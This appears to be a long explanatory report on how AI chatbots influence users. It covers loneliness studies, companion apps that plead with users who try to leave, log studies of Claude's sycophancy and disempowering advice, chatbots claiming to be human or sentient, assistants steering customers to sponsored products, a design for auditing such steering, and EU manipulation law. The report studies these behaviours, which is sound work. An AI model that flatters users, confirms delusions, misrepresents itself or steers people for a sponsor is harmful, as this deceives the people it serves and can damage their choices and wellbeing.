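Heavier users of chatbots are often lonelier, but this doesn't show that chatbots made them so. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who spent more time on it ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people, even after the researchers accounted for their starting levels on these measures. But participants chose how long to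 talk, and someone whose friends have moved away may talk to a chatbot more because she is lonely.

Fang and colleagues randomly assigned the kind of chatbot (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and the kind of conversation. People with either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people with text, once the researchers adjusted for time spent with the chatbot. That adjustment complicates the comparison because the voices led people to talk for longer (6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice, against 4.4 with text). Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but every group used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain the drop.

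Other results point to a benefit or no effect. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), an earlier study led by De Freitas, people felt less lonely after each daily session with a companion, and significantly less lonely than a control group on four of seven days. The study measured relief straight after a chat and analysed only people who completed the whole week. Kirk and colleagues found that a month of relationship-seeking made no difference to emotional health (0.00 SD, 95% CI −0.05 to 0.05) or social health (0.04 SD, −0.02 to 0.10). A few vulnerable people could still be harmed even when the average effect is close to zero.

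The farewell experiments prove that the apps steer users, but not that anyone was worse off, and 82 seconds is little time to lose. In Akbulut and colleagues' terms, a companion that claims to suffer when a user leaves may cause process harm however long the user stays. Showing outcome harm would require evidence that the user lost sleep, money or time with friends because of the companion. A company could test this by giving randomly chosen users neutral farewells for several months and comparing their sleep, spending and social lives with those of other users. De Freitas and colleagues call for long-term studies in natural settings, including studies of adolescents.

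### What regulators have done

Regulators have so far produced more inquiries than findings about these tactics. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies to provide information about their companion chatbots, including how they use what people tell them. Its report was still forthcoming in June 2026, according to Miller and Swift's *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says* (2026). Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, published a discussion paper in November, which its *Artificial Intimacy* (2026) presents alongside research on how people use companions. Italy's data protection authority has fined Replika €5 million, but for its handling of personal data rather than for these tactics. Rauh and colleagues found similar problems in the privacy policies of other companion apps.

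The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI system, but companions may contradict this notice. In *The Ticker Tape*, Phillips reports asking characters on Character.ai in November 2026 whether they were human. Two said yes, one while playing Oscar Wilde. A notice may also do little to weaken the farewell tactics, because participants in the experiments knew they were talking to an AI companion and many still answered its pleas politely.

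Stricter rules can hurt users too. After China tightened its regulations on AI companions, one woman cried for days over losing her AI boyfriend, according to the Associated Press's *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026). A narrower rule that stops companions from pleading with users who try to leave would let users keep their companions.

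## What conversation logs show about assistants in use

The audit of companion apps used goodbyes written by the researchers, so it couldn't measure how often real users get a manipulative reply. Conversation logs can help estimate this because they record what people asked and what the assistant answered outside any experiment. They also show which subjects come up in the risky exchanges. But logs have no control group, so they can't show what the same people would have done after different replies.

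In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues analysed about 1.5 million conversations randomly sampled from Claude.ai, the consumer version of Claude, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

### Beliefs, value judgments and actions

Sharma and colleagues studied what they call situational disempowerment. People are situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. The researchers could seldom tell someone's values from a transcript, so they mostly rated each conversation's potential to disempower the user.

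Suppose a woman misses her sister's birthday dinner and asks Claude about it. If Claude assures her that her sister is only pretending to be hurt, it may distort her beliefs. If she asks whether she is a bad person and accepts Claude's answer, she has let Claude make a value judgment for her. If she has Claude write the apology and sends it unread, she has delegated an action that ought to express her own values.

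The rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Potential for | Example of a severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a delusion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgments | The user relies on Claude for moral judgments in general | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

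The study's main finding is that severe forms of each category occur in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. If no conversation fell into two categories, the combined rate would be about one in 700.

The ratings for value judgments and actions depend heavily on what the user does. Someone who asked Claude to make every decision and got excellent advice could receive the highest rating for actions, while a reader who bought the thriller because Claude listed it first would probably receive none. The study therefore measures something different from steering, although the two overlap when a user would have decided differently without Claude.

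### How software rated the conversations

The researchers used Clio, a tool that lets them study conversations without reading them. It worked in four steps:

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations with little relevance, such as coding help, and those in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35%.
2. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" in the three categories. It also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make disempowerment more likely, such as attachment to Claude.
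3. Where the potential was moderate or severe, Opus looked for signs that it had been realised, such as the user expressing regret.
4. Opus described the relevant behaviour in each conversation. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group without identifying anyone.

To check Opus's ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus gave the same rating as the person 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. A "severe" rating from Opus counts towards the 96% even when the person chose "moderate".

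Small error rates matter because severe cases are so rare. About 1,140 conversations received a severe rating for distorted beliefs. If Opus had wrongly given that rating to 0.5% of the conversations that passed the first step, those mistakes would account for about 550 of the 1,140, nearly half. Fifty test conversations are too few to rule out an error rate that low. In a separate check on 5,000 conversations, the first step also wrongly discarded about 12% of those that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

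Claude models also rated Claude's replies, and a model can rate its own family too leniently, as Gemini did in DarkBench. Sharma and colleagues published their prompts, so others could repeat the ratings with a different company's model on conversations they have access to.

### Which subjects carried the most risk

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential in at least one category. The rate was roughly 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development. (The chart in Anthropic's summary puts relationships at about 9.5%.)

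Software made up about 40% of conversations, which kept the overall rate low. An assistant used mainly for personal advice would probably have a higher rate. The day of the week could also matter, because personal use rises from around 35% of Claude conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, according to Anthropic (2026).

About one in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Conversations were more likely to have disempowerment potential when the user was vulnerable, was attached to Claude, depended on it or treated it as an authority. Part of this link may come from the method, because the same model made all the ratings from the same transcript. For example, a user who wrote "tell me what to do" before every small decision could score highly for both dependence and handing over actions.

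In conversations that could distort users' beliefs, Claude more often agreed too readily with what users already believed than invented falsehoods. Invented falsehoods were rare. Claude sometimes used words like "CONFIRMED", and users then built on those beliefs. In conversations about value judgments, users typically asked whether they were in the wrong or what a partner's behaviour meant, and Claude gave a verdict. In conversations about actions, Claude most commonly wrote a complete script. Some users got romantic messages with exact wording, emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before sending. Users had usually asked for this help and seldom objected to it.

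These descriptions are less reliable than the severity ratings, because the researchers used the group summaries to judge how common each pattern was. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns against using such summaries to measure how often a behaviour occurs. It says they tend to overstate problems, partly because the instructions encourage the model to identify harmful behaviour. A summary may, for example, describe ordinary agreement as "uncritical sycophancy". The grouping had been validated only for conversation topics, not for judgments about Claude's behaviour.

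### Users who acted and regretted it

Opus flagged roughly 720 conversations (0.048%) for signs that a user had adopted a false belief, and often acted on it. It flagged about 270 (0.018%) for signs that a user had acted against their values.

One group summary covers about 50 cases in which people sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. Many regretted it at once, feeling that the message hadn't sounded like them or that they should have trusted their own intuition. Some reported that they had been blocked or rejected, or that the conflict had got worse. Another summary describes about 50 people who came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories. Some ended relationships or confronted people, and most continued to believe the theories.

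Expressions of regret are the closest thing to evidence of steering in the logs, because a person who says she should have followed her own instinct is saying what she would otherwise have done. She could be wrong, since a relationship that ended after a bad message might have ended anyway. Because the researchers studied each conversation separately, the count also misses anyone who regretted a message but never returned to the same conversation to say so. They had only a handful of confirmed examples for testing this part of the method.

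### What users liked, and what changed in a year

Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or down, which shares its text with Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations rated this way from late 2024 to late 2025, looking at whether they could distort users' beliefs about reality, their value judgements or their actions. In all three categories, users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and the pattern was similar across subjects.

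Approval ratings were well below average where users appeared to have acted against their values, but above average where they appeared to have adopted false beliefs. People who believe something false don't usually know it, so developers can't detect the problem from their ratings. Approval was also low where users seemed to have adopted value judgments that weren't their own. That result deserves little weight because the researchers had found no confirmed example to test the classifier on.

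The logs can't show whether users would have liked a more careful reply just as much. Still, training a model on these ratings could reward the risky replies, as happened with simulated users.

To see whether real training does this, the researchers tested a preference model. Such models predict which replies people would prefer, and those predictions supply the reward during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Claude wrote 3,600 artificial conversations that invited a disempowering reply, and the researchers kept the 360 most likely to get one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and the researchers used the preference model to pick the best reply from sets of increasing size. If the model had tended to score disempowering replies higher, they would have made up a growing share of the picks as the sets got larger.

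The share of disempowering replies barely changed. On these prompts, the preference model neither strongly encouraged such replies nor discouraged them, so training with it would probably not change the problem much. The model that graded the replies sometimes graded identical advice differently because one reply added a phrase like "but you know best", so a small bias could have gone unnoticed.

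In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common over the year, especially from about June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, whereas a new model might have caused a sudden jump. Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined with each generation of models. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles, or more vulnerable people may have started giving ratings.

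Better models could even have produced the rise by making fewer mistakes. Suppose 100 people rate a conversation each month, and 5 of the conversations are risky. If 40 people stop rating because a better model no longer makes the coding errors they complained about, the risky share rises from 5% to 8.3% (5 of 60), although the number of risky conversations is the same. The rate also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't be the whole explanation, but fewer complaints could have raised the rate within each subject too.

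### How often people raise elections

The eight-week experiment suggested that an assistant gets few chances to argue about politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (14 October 2026) reports how often users raise the subject themselves, based on 250,000 conversations from one week. Among US users, 5.75% of conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. Only about 0.01%, or roughly 25 conversations at most, included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for.

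Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that by Election Day, about 10% of US conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, ten times the share in the October analysis. In the last weeks before the 2024 US vote, election-related activity had reached just over 1% of use across Anthropic's products, according to its *Elections and AI in 2024*. The periods and products differ, so these figures don't measure the growth precisely.

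The measured share of political conversations depends heavily on how politics is defined. *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*, an outside analysis of data that Anthropic released for April and May 2026, puts the share at about half a percent of US conversations, compared with the 5.75% figure. It counts only conversations whose main topic was politics or public records. About 3% of those ended in advice or a recommendation, while nearly half produced an explanation. Elections seem to prompt political conversations, since their share rose by about 20% in eight states that held primaries in May, relative to 22 states that voted later.

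The number of requests for a recommendation is a poor measure of how much Claude influences votes. When a voter asks where two candidates stand, Claude's answer includes some positions and omits others. In the eight-week experiment, the slanted description of social media changed people's views largely through omission. Claude's influence could be greatest in contests that people know little about. According to Anthropic's figures, users were much more likely to ask for help deciding in judicial races and on ballot measures.

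Claude sometimes picks a candidate. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes it recommending Karen Bass, the incumbent mayor of Los Angeles, over a city council member. The logs can't show how many people followed such advice, or how many would have voted the same way without it.

### Conversations that users donated or published

Other companies have published less about steering. OpenAI has estimated how many of its users show signs of mental health problems, such as suicidal intentions, but these estimates provide little evidence of how ChatGPT's replies affected those users. Outside researchers therefore often rely on conversations that users give them.

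*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people whose use of a chatbot had reportedly harmed them psychologically. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21.2% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Conversations tended to continue much longer after either side expressed romantic interest or friendship. Affection may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more affectionate.

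These logs cover long histories, and journalists had confirmed some of the events described in them. But the researchers selected people who reported harm and whose logs showed delusions, so the results don't show how often such harm occurs. The researchers also didn't compare them with people who weren't harmed. If chatbots flatter those people in 80% of messages too, sycophancy alone can't explain the delusions.

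Accounts from friends and relatives can cover what happened after a chat ended. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) draws on 185 reports from users and people who knew of their experiences, 102 of which involved delusions. These reports have the same selection problem, since people with nothing to report had no reason to take part.

Donors also choose what to share. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) started with 553 donated transcripts from Replika and Character.AI but kept only 145 after excluding short conversations and role play unconnected to the user's real identity.

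WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, is much larger but covers only old models. Its users agreed twice to publication, which may have discouraged some from discussing private matters. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) uses 100,000 WildChat conversations, excluding sexually explicit ones. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that recent usage reports from AI companies don't mention erotic conversations either, although many people have them. Studies that leave out such conversations may miss some of the users most attached to a chatbot.

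### Who can check a company's figures

Companies choose which results from their own logs to publish. In *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes the researcher Anka Reuel, who says that no independent source can corroborate these results. Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, a public platform that collects and analyses real conversations to help provide independent evidence.

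In 2026, Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, use its tool, now called Anthropic Insights, to study their own questions. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations. The teams could publish unwelcome findings, but they saw only grouped results. Anthropic reviewed these results first and removed or edited less than 5% of them.

The Stanford team found that in more than half of conversations, people gave Claude work that affects others or is hard to undo. But the user set the direction in nearly three-quarters, and people usually adapted what Claude wrote instead of using it word for word. The users who sent Claude's messages unchanged and regretted it were therefore not typical.

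Outside researchers still can't read the conversations behind the results, which makes mistakes hard to catch. They tested their questions on WildChat first, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's data. Anthropic withheld all the results for one of the Oxford team's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had caused errors in the tool's output.

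## How to design an assessment of one assistant

Suppose an online electronics shop has an assistant that remembers customers' earlier purchases and conversations. When a manufacturer pays for promotion, the shop adds an instruction to the system prompt to favour that manufacturer's product. A consumer organisation wants to know whether the assistant steers customers, and the shop agrees to cooperate.

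### From the decision to the disclosure

The assessors need to name one decision to test, such as which of five pairs of headphones a customer buys with a budget of €150, because "Does the assistant influence people?" is too broad a question. For each customer, a computer picks one of the five pairs at random as the sponsored pair. If promotion has no effect, about 20% of customers will buy the pair that was sponsored for them.

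The next step is to choose a comparison, which determines what question the experiment answers.

| Compared with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| No AI, only a printed list of the five pairs | The whole effect of the assistant, including any useful information it adds |
| A search page showing the same five pairs | The effect of replacing search with a conversation |
| The same assistant without the sponsor instruction | The effect of the instruction |
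| The same assistant with no stored notes | The effect of memory |

To study sponsorship, the assessors should mainly compare the same assistant with and without the instruction. Without it, the assistant still has to put one pair first, so the software should shuffle the order of the products it receives. To study memory, they should delete the notes but keep any instruction to personalise, because several earlier experiments removed both and couldn't separate their effects.

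The main outcome is whether the customer buys the sponsored pair. The assessors should also record the price, whether the pair meets requirements the customer wrote down before the conversation, and whether the customer returns it within a month. The price matters because promotion can be expensive for users. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test of 23 models, most of which recommended a sponsored flight costing about twice as much when the operator gently nudged them to. Counting manipulative cues in the replies is also useful, but how often a model uses them is a poor measure of how well they work.

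The assessors also need to log whether the assistant ever promoted the sponsored pair to each customer, because some people will ask only about delivery times. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in their covert group to encounter the argument about basic income, but they estimated that reaching even 60% of the group would have taken another 11 weeks without the economic prompts they added. The main analysis should still compare everyone assigned to each version. Beside it, the assessors should report an estimate that corrects for customers who never received the promotion.

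Finally, the assessors show every customer a plain comparison of the five pairs, along with the sponsor instruction if there was one, and offer a free exchange. The bookshop experiment offered a dollar in place of the book, but offering a rival product tests more directly whether someone was steered to the wrong one. Customers whose assistant had no sponsor instruction should get the same offer, because some people change their minds about any purchase.

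Suppose 40% of customers buy the sponsored pair with the instruction and 20% without it. After the exchange, the shares are 32% and 19%. The effect falls from 20 percentage points to 13, so about a third of it disappears once customers know what happened. Some customers may have switched out of annoyance. The assessors could check this by giving a random half of customers the product comparison first and telling them about the sponsorship only after they had decided whether to exchange.

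### How many customers the test needs

A study's power is the probability that it will find a statistically significant difference if the true difference is as large as the researchers assume. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. For two groups with rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the approximate number of people needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

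The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level and the 0.84 from 80% power. The square of their sum is 7.84, so detecting a difference between 20% and 30% requires 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) ÷ 0.01, or about 290 people per group.

| Rates to tell apart | People per group |
|---|---|
| 20% and 40% | About 80 |
| 20% and 30% | About 290 |
| 20% and 26% | About 770 |
| 20% and 25% | About 1,090 |

The third row shows why delivery matters. If promotion raises sales of the sponsored pair by 10 points among people who encounter it, but only 60% do, the average effect is 6 points, and the assessors would need about 770 people per group instead of 290.

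### Testing memory and sponsorship together

The consumer organisation may suspect that memory makes promotion more effective, because the assistant can connect the sponsored pair to things it knows about the customer. To test this, the assessors randomly assign 1,600 customers to four groups of 400. Suppose these are the shares who buy the sponsored pair:

| | No sponsor instruction | Sponsor instruction | Difference |
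|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 20% | 40% | 20 pp |
| Memory | 22% | 48% | 26 pp |

The instruction adds 26 points with memory and 20 without, so memory appears to add 6 points to the effect of promotion. Statisticians call this difference between two differences an interaction. Its margin of error combines the uncertainty in all four groups:

1.96 × √[(0.20 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.22 × 0.78 + 0.48 × 0.52) ÷ 400] ≈ 0.089.

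The 95% confidence interval is therefore 6 points plus or minus about 9, or roughly −3 to 15. Memory might make promotion slightly less effective, or nearly double its effect. Reporting that "memory made no significant difference" would be true but misleading, because the experiment is too imprecise to show which.

The same data are enough to estimate the instruction's average effect well. It adds an average of 23 points across customers with and without memory, with an interval of about 19 to 27. To detect an interaction of 6 points with 80% power, the assessors would need about 1,790 people in each of the four groups, or more than 7,000 in all. A large shop could recruit that many customers in a day, but most academic teams could not afford to.

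This design also provides little information about the effect of memory on its own. The sponsored pair is chosen at random, so there is no reason to expect it to match a customer's notes, and the 2-point gap between the groups without the instruction is probably due to chance. To measure the effect of memory, the assessors should count how often people buy the pair that best matches their own notes, with and without memory.

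### What outsiders can test without the company

If the shop refused to cooperate, the assessors could still set up accounts with different purchase histories, for example some with cheap electronics and others with expensive ones. They would then ask the same question from each account, in the same country and at the same time, and compare the answers. *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat*, an audit of several providers published in 2026, found that describing the user changed which brands chatbots recommended.

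Test accounts that follow simple rules can behave too predictably to resemble a person. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) proposes having AI agents run the accounts, so researchers can vary one attribute, such as age, while the rest of the behaviour stays realistic. The agents are still simulated users, so researchers cannot infer from their purchases what a person would buy.

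Auditors must also repeat each question, because an assistant can give different answers to identical requests. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. They asked each system 117 product questions that real people had put to chatbots, three times each. ChatGPT expressed a first-person preference, such as "my pick", in 79% of the replies that recommended a product, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. But for 27% to 40% of the questions, depending on the system, the replies differed in whether they called any product the best.

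This variation is the baseline for comparing accounts. If two identical accounts get different top recommendations 30% of the time, and two accounts with different histories do so 45% of the time, only 15 percentage points of the difference can be attributed to the histories. An auditor with only one account of each kind could not tell whether a difference came from personalisation or from chance.

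Sending questions through the API, the connection that companies provide for software developers, is cheaper, but the results may not match what customers see. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent each question to the consumer website and the API less than a third of a second apart. Of all the web domains displayed in a pair of replies, an average of only 12.0% appeared in both for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Gemini. The researchers used logged-out accounts with no history, so their audit couldn't test memory.

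Real users can supply the missing histories. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, paid 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste 13 prompts into their own accounts and send back the answers. When the prompts asked for company recommendations, Tesla appeared in 93% of the answers from the API but only 35% of those from users' accounts. Wang and colleagues attribute such gaps to personalisation, which is probably part of the explanation. However, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found large differences between website and API even without user history. A better comparison would have the same users ask each question with memory on and with memory off.

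Some questions remain out of reach without the company's records.

| Question | What outsiders can do | What only the company's records can show |
|---|---|---|
| Do customers with different histories get different recommendations? | Compare many paired accounts, or collect answers from real users | Which notes the software inserted before each reply |
| Did anyone tell the assistant to favour a product? | Look for a consistent slant | The system prompt, the training objectives and the contracts with sponsors |
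| How often does promotion reach customers? | Estimate it from donated conversations, which may be unrepresentative | The share of all conversations that contained it |
| Does it change what people buy? | Run an experiment on a copy of the shop | Purchases by customers whom the shop randomly assigned to different versions |

The law may give researchers access to some of these records. At the end of August 2026, the European Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, OpenAI must therefore address risks to consumers, submit to independent audits and give researchers access to data.

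### Problems that affect every design

People behave differently when they guess what a study is about. A participant who suspects the experiment is about advertising may avoid whatever the assistant praises, while one who wants to help the researchers may choose it. The assessors can describe the study as research on shopping, ask people at the end what they thought it was testing, and then explain its real purpose. Running the experiment on the shop's ordinary customers would reduce the problem further and avoid relying on paid participants, who may care little about the headphones.

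Simulated customers are useful for rehearsing the experiment and finding software faults. The results should come from real people, because simulated participants in the Google DeepMind experiments encountered about twice as many manipulative cues as real ones did.

If a language model rates the replies, its mistakes can make a real difference look smaller. Suppose the assistant describes rival products unfairly in 30% of replies with the sponsor instruction and 10% without it. If the model catches 80% of unfair replies but also flags 10% of fair ones, the measured rates would be 31% and 17%, a gap of 14 points instead of 20. If it is more lenient towards one version, the measured gap could be too large or too small. In the product audit, researchers first labelled a sample themselves and settled their disagreements, then checked the AI annotator against those labels. The assessors should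 do the same for each version separately, without telling the human raters which version they are reading.

Measuring many outcomes makes a false alarm more likely. With ten independent outcomes and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Researchers usually guard against this by naming one main outcome before collecting data and applying a stricter threshold to the others. A stricter threshold requires more participants. Detecting a difference between 20% and 30% would take about 290 people per group at the 5% threshold, and about 490 if that 5% were divided among ten outcomes.

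The shop might also update its model during the assessment. If customers in every group use the assistant during the same weeks, the comparison between groups remains fair, but the result is an average over two models. It may describe neither of them, and it could be out of date by the time anyone reads it. The assessors should record the model version with every reply if they can. ChatGPT's website didn't show logged-out users the model version, so the product auditors could only ask the chatbot which model it was and couldn't verify its answer.

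Ethics limits what an experiment can show about serious harm, so Akbulut and colleagues chose to measure outcomes that fell short of significant harm. In the headphone experiment, the assessors can make sure that every pair is decent and refund anyone who overpaid, but they could not run a similar experiment that steered people towards ruinous loans. For decisions like that, they would have to study what the company had already done, for example by comparing customers before and after it introduced a sponsor instruction. Such comparisons are weaker because prices or the economy could have changed at the same time.

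### Deciding whether the influence was bad for the customer

The hardest problem is deciding whether to assess a choice by what the user wanted beforehand or by what she thinks of it later, and a larger sample or a better judge would not solve it. Suppose a customer writes that she wants headphones for the train and hopes to spend €60. The assistant talks her into a sponsored pair that costs €140 and blocks out noise. She overspent by €80 by the standard she set beforehand, but a month later she says she has never made a better purchase.

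She may hold her later opinion because the assistant told her about something she had never considered, because she is justifying an expensive choice, or because the assistant changed what she wants from headphones. As in the formal models of changing preferences, neither her original wishes nor her later satisfaction is a reliable standard on its own. An audio expert could judge the sound quality, but not whether a quiet journey is worth €80 to her.

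The assessors can find cases in which these standards agree. If the assistant steers a customer to a €90 pair when the shop sells the same model under another name for €70, with the same guarantee and delivery date, she gains nothing for the extra €20. The assessors could include both versions among the five pairs, make the more expensive one the sponsored pair for a random half of customers, and refund the difference later. The increase in purchases of the more expensive version when it is sponsored would be a cautious measure of harm. It would miss anyone who bought a pair that was merely unsuitable, but it wouldn't depend on the assessors' opinion of what people ought to want.

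For everything else, the assessors should report each standard separately: whether the purchase met the customer's original requirements, whether she kept it after learning about the promotion, and what she thought of it after a month. If promotion makes all three worse, the case for harm is strong. If the results conflict, combining them into a single score would hide a disagreement about values.

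### What EU law would require

Regulators need a rule that decides such cases. The EU's AI Act has banned certain forms of manipulation since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide the main ban, Article 5(1)(a), into four conditions, all of which must hold:

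1. A company places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses techniques that are subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". People consequently make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
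4. This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also applies only where there is significant harm. Loneliness doesn't count as such a situation, although exploiting it could still fall under the main ban. Companies that break either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

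The assessment could supply much of the evidence for the second and third conditions. The sponsor instruction and the replies would show which techniques the assistant used, and the comparison between groups would show that customers made different decisions because of those techniques. But a difference in purchases isn't enough, since honest advice also changes what people buy. The assessors would also need to show that customers didn't know or misunderstood something important, such as that the cheaper duplicate existed.

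The guidelines don't require intent, so they cover a system that learned manipulative techniques in training without anyone wanting it to. A company has a defence if the behaviour was incidental and the company took appropriate precautions. Authorities normally consider the effect on an average member of the targeted group, but when manipulation is highly personalised, they can consider particular individuals instead. This matters because an average can hide the effect of memory.

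"Significant harm" is the condition that most of the research would fail to meet, and the Act doesn't define it. The Commission's guidelines cover physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. Under them, authorities should consider the harm's severity, cumulative effects, scale, duration and reversibility, and the vulnerability of the people affected. The table applies these factors to several kinds of evidence, but an authority would have to decide each real case on its own facts.

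| Evidence | Could it show significant harm? |
|---|---|
| A benchmark finds appeals to guilt in 30% of replies | No. It shows a technique but no effect on anyone |
| Customers pay €20 too much for headphones they can return | Very unlikely. The loss is small and reversible |
| A companion's plea keeps users in a chat for another minute | Very unlikely, unless it is part of a pattern that causes lasting dependence |
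| Bank records show that customers steered to costly loans fell into long-term debt | Plausibly. The loss is large and hard to reverse |
| Chat logs and medical records show that a companion fostered dependence and a user then harmed themselves | Plausibly. The guidelines give a similar example |

The guidelines require the effect on each person to be material and significant, however many people are affected. If a million customers each overpaid by €20, the €20 million total would not be enough by itself to meet this requirement. Akbulut and colleagues worried about this kind of loss, which is small for each person but large in total.

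Researchers don't have to wait for harm to occur, because the ban also covers harm that is reasonably likely, and the guidelines require only a plausible causal link, not experimental proof. The strongest case would combine several kinds of evidence. A randomised experiment with low stakes could show that the assistant's technique changes decisions. Logs could show that the company's assistant uses the same technique when people choose loans, and financial records could show what happened to those people. Internal risk assessments and complaints would also help, since authorities consider whether the company could have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it.

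The assessors may have to comply with the ban themselves. The Act exempts research on systems before their release, and systems that exist only for scientific research, but under the guidelines the first exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. An experiment on a copy of the shop is therefore legally safer than one that adds manipulation to the real assistant.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports on an October 2026 investigation. The investigation concerns agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that hacked other companies, so it is unlikely to clarify what significant harm from manipulation means.

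Consumer law is a more promising route for a case about headphones. The EU's existing rules on unfair commercial practices don't require significant harm, and an authority only has to show that a practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision. Even an accurate comparison can break these rules if it is presented in a misleading way.

On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed replacing those rules with a Digital Fairness Act. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10(1) would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The ban would apply to every trader with an online interface, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for some infringements that affect consumers across the EU. Parliament and the member states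 have yet to take positions. If the ban passed in this form, proof that the assistant's slanted descriptions led customers to buy the more expensive duplicate could support a case without evidence of serious harm.
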